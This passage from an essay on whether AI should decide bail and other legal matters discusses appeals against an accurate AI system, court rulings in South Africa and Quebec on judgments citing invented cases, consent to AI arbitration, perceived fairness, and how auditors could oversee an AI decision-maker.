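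Defenders can reply that Ames would have a right of appeal to a human judge, but the system's accuracy gives that judge a reason to defer to it. Suppose, as before, that the system is wrong in 6% of cases and a judge in 10%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If the judge reconsidered all 10,000 cases, the two would disagree in 1,480 of them. The system would be wrong in 540 of these (6% of 10,000, times the 90% chance that the judge is right) and the judge in the other 940, so the system would be right in about 64% of their disagreements. A judge who knew this and had only the same file could reduce her mistakes by upholding every decision, which would make the appeal a formality.

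An appeal could still be useful in two situations. Ames might show the judge evidence the system never received, such as the doctor's letter. Or he might argue that the standard itself is unjust, which would be a problem even if the system applied it accurately. Amsterdam's Participation Council made this kind of objection to the city's welfare model. A court could meet much of the objection by guaranteeing both kinds of appeal, but it would still need human judges who hear enough cases to stay good at deciding them.

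### An invented case in a South African judgment

Courts have begun to face similar questions when they suspect that a human judge let AI do the work. In the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026), a divorced father wanted to move two children from a private school to a cheaper public one. An acting judge, a lawyer serving temporarily on the bench, ruled that they should stay where they were while the father pursued a further appeal. Shortly before three judges heard the father's challenge to that ruling, his lawyers gave them a list of 11 discrepancies in it (the table in the judgment has 12). Some citations led to unrelated cases, and some quotations contained passages from other judgments. One case, cited in five paragraphs, didn't exist. The mother's lawyers agreed that the list was accurate.

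All three judges left the order in place on 31 July 2026, and two of them saw no need to discuss AI. The third, Justice Ingrid Opperman, wrote that AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case. She made no finding that anyone had used it, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to explain. She then reconsidered the legal question using real cases and agreed that the children should stay.

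She wrote, "Judicial authority must remain human, accountable and transparent." If she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a violation of section 34 of the constitution, which guarantees a fair public hearing before a court or another independent tribunal.

A South African judge has said that adjudication by machine would be unconstitutional, apparently the first judge there to do so, according to *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the law firm Webber Wentzel. The statement doesn't bind other courts, because the outcome of the case didn't depend on it. The firm finds more support in the constitution's wording, which allows a suitable "woman or man" to become a judge and requires an oath. That is a good legal argument, but it can't settle the moral question of whether machines should judge. Volokh accepts that the United States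 would probably have to amend its constitutions before AI could judge, and people in either country could still disagree about whether to make such a change.

The case also shows how little accountability a human judge can face. Opperman sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council, which regulates lawyers, so that it could investigate. She pointed out that the constitution has no procedure for removing acting judges. The easy response to misconduct is to decline to reappoint them, which leaves no public finding and lets them go back to practising law. Still, the council can require a person, but not a machine, to explain what happened.

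In *Judges under AI scrutiny*, Nzimande (2026) argues that the errors mattered even though the order was right, because a judgment also becomes law, and the courts and citizens who rely on it can expect it to reflect independent judicial thought. Invented cases can also lead to the wrong result. In October 2026 a labour court criticised a commissioner who had let six dismissed postal workers pursue their claims based on a judgment that didn't exist, when real law barred the proceedings, according to allAfrica's *South Africa* (2026). The imagined bail system would never invent a case, so an objection to it would have to rest only on the value of independent human thought.

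A right to a human judge would also be hard to enforce against a system like that, because nobody would have a reason to investigate if the AI made no mistakes. In *FJL v TGO*, the father's lawyers found the discrepancies by checking the citations, and even then Opperman couldn't establish how they had arisen. Webber Wentzel notes that the best evidence is unavailable because judges' deliberations are confidential.

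Disclosure would help, but the rules on it differ. Guidance for judges in England and Wales and in New Zealand doesn't generally require them to disclose their use of AI. The Council of Europe's non-binding 2025 guidelines give parties a right to know which parts of a decision generative AI assisted with. South Africa's draft policy would reportedly require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI and the tool they used.

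### The Quebec award and the difference consent makes

Three months before *FJL v TGO*, the Quebec Superior Court (2026) annulled an arbitrator's award because it cited invented authorities. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, a company that provided accommodation for adults sought about C$1.2 million in retroactive payments from Quebec's health authority. Its contract required notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but its representative gave notice nearly three years later, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim.

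That result was legally defensible, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice requirement. Even if the arbitrator had misread the law, the Quebec Superior Court couldn't have annulled the award for that reason alone. It annulled the award because of how he had reached it. None of the authorities he used to support his own reasoning existed, and the court concluded that he had probably delegated the decision to AI without checking its output.

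The court reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator can expect him to make the decision. It said he should also write the reasons himself, because people often discover that their first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. An arbitrator may still use clerks and research assistants, as long as he remains responsible for the writing.

A defensible result saved the South African order but not the Quebec award, mainly because the two courts had different powers. Opperman could decide the question again using real law, but a Quebec court reviewing an arbitration can't re-decide the dispute, so it had to examine the procedure. In the translated excerpts that Barry Sookman (2026) published, the court acknowledges that an ordinary appeal might turn out differently, and that minor use of AI wouldn't necessarily void an award.

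The blog Administrative Law Matters treats the ruling as a basic case of improper delegation, since the parties had appointed the arbitrator and not ChatGPT. That objection no longer applies if the parties knowingly appoint the machine. In *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, Milo (2026) recalls a South African case in which he drafted an award as an arbitrator's assistant and the losing side asked the courts to overturn it. The Supreme Court of Appeal upheld the award because the parties had agreed to his assistance and the arbitrator had exercised his own judgment. Milo thinks that properly informed parties can also agree to give AI a larger role. Businesses that opt in to the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator agree to such a role, though a human still issues the award.

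Consent gives a bail court much less justification for letting a machine decide. Ames didn't choose to have a dispute with the state. If he can have a machine's decision now or wait three nights in jail for a judge, choosing the machine is poor evidence that he finds it acceptable. The court could make the choice more meaningful by offering a judge within the same hour, but he could still give up only his own claim to a human decision. People whom a released defendant might harm also have an interest in who decides, and nobody has asked for their consent.

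### Whether people would find it fair

*Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Peluso Lopes, 2025) describes laboratory experiments in which John Thibaut and Laurens Walker varied how much control the parties to a trial had over presenting their evidence and arguments. Participants thought the results were fairer when the parties had more control, regardless of who won. Later studies of real hearings supported this, and also found that people more readily obey decisions when they consider the procedure fair.

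The psychologist Tom Tyler identified four things that people look for: a chance to put their side of the case (voice), a decision-maker who is trying to be fair to them (trust), respect for them as members of society (standing), and even-handed treatment (neutrality). A machine might do well on neutrality, especially if a defendant knew it had passed its audits. It would probably do worse on trust and standing, since a defendant may not believe that it is trying to be fair or that it respects him. Peluso Lopes argues that AI can damage the perceived fairness of a trial in ways that human judges don't.

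Thibaut and Walker compared procedures run by people, so applying their results to AI judges is an inference. To isolate the effect of the machine, an experimenter would have to give all participants the same hearing and decision, tell only half of them that an AI had made it, and describe the decision-maker to both groups as equally accurate. Otherwise, participants might rate the AI lower because they expected it to make more mistakes, an objection that wouldn't apply to an AI that made fewer mistakes than a human judge.

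Even a clear result wouldn't settle whether Ames has a right to a human judge. People value the chance to speak even when it is unlikely to affect the outcome, so a court could raise its ratings by letting Ames address the system for five minutes and then discarding what he said. He might feel better treated, but he would have gained nothing else. Many people once wrongly thought that juries that excluded women were fair. Distrust of a new kind of judge can be mistaken too, and it may fade as people get used to the machine, as Re and Solow-Niederman predict. Ames's claim, if he has one, shouldn't depend on the year of the survey.

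Perceptions still matter to a bail court because defendants who think they had a fair hearing may be more likely to come back for the next one. A system that people distrust could therefore cause some of the missed court dates it is supposed to prevent. An auditor could check this by comparing attendance after human and machine decisions.

### What auditors would do in either case

If the objections succeed, no audit result could justify letting the system decide whether Ames goes to jail. India's draft rules already take this approach to risk scores. The bail system could still advise a judge where the law allowed it, but auditors would have to test its advice and check the court's records to see how the judge used it. If she adopted 9,990 of 10,000 recommendations and spent less than a minute on each, the system would in effect be deciding the cases.

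If the objections fail, auditors would have to take over much of the work judges do now. They would need to sample live decisions all year, because no judge would see most of them. They would also have to be independent of the officials who set the standard, and publish every change to it, so that nobody could jail many more people by quietly lowering a cut-off.

If one system made every decision, the auditors would also lose one of their best sources of evidence, the differences between lenient and strict judges. After a few years, nobody could be sure that the system still made fewer mistakes than people would. The court could keep comparing the two by sending a random 5% of cases to human judges. That would give auditors 500 human decisions a year in Ames's county and keep some judges in practice in case the court ever had to switch the system off.
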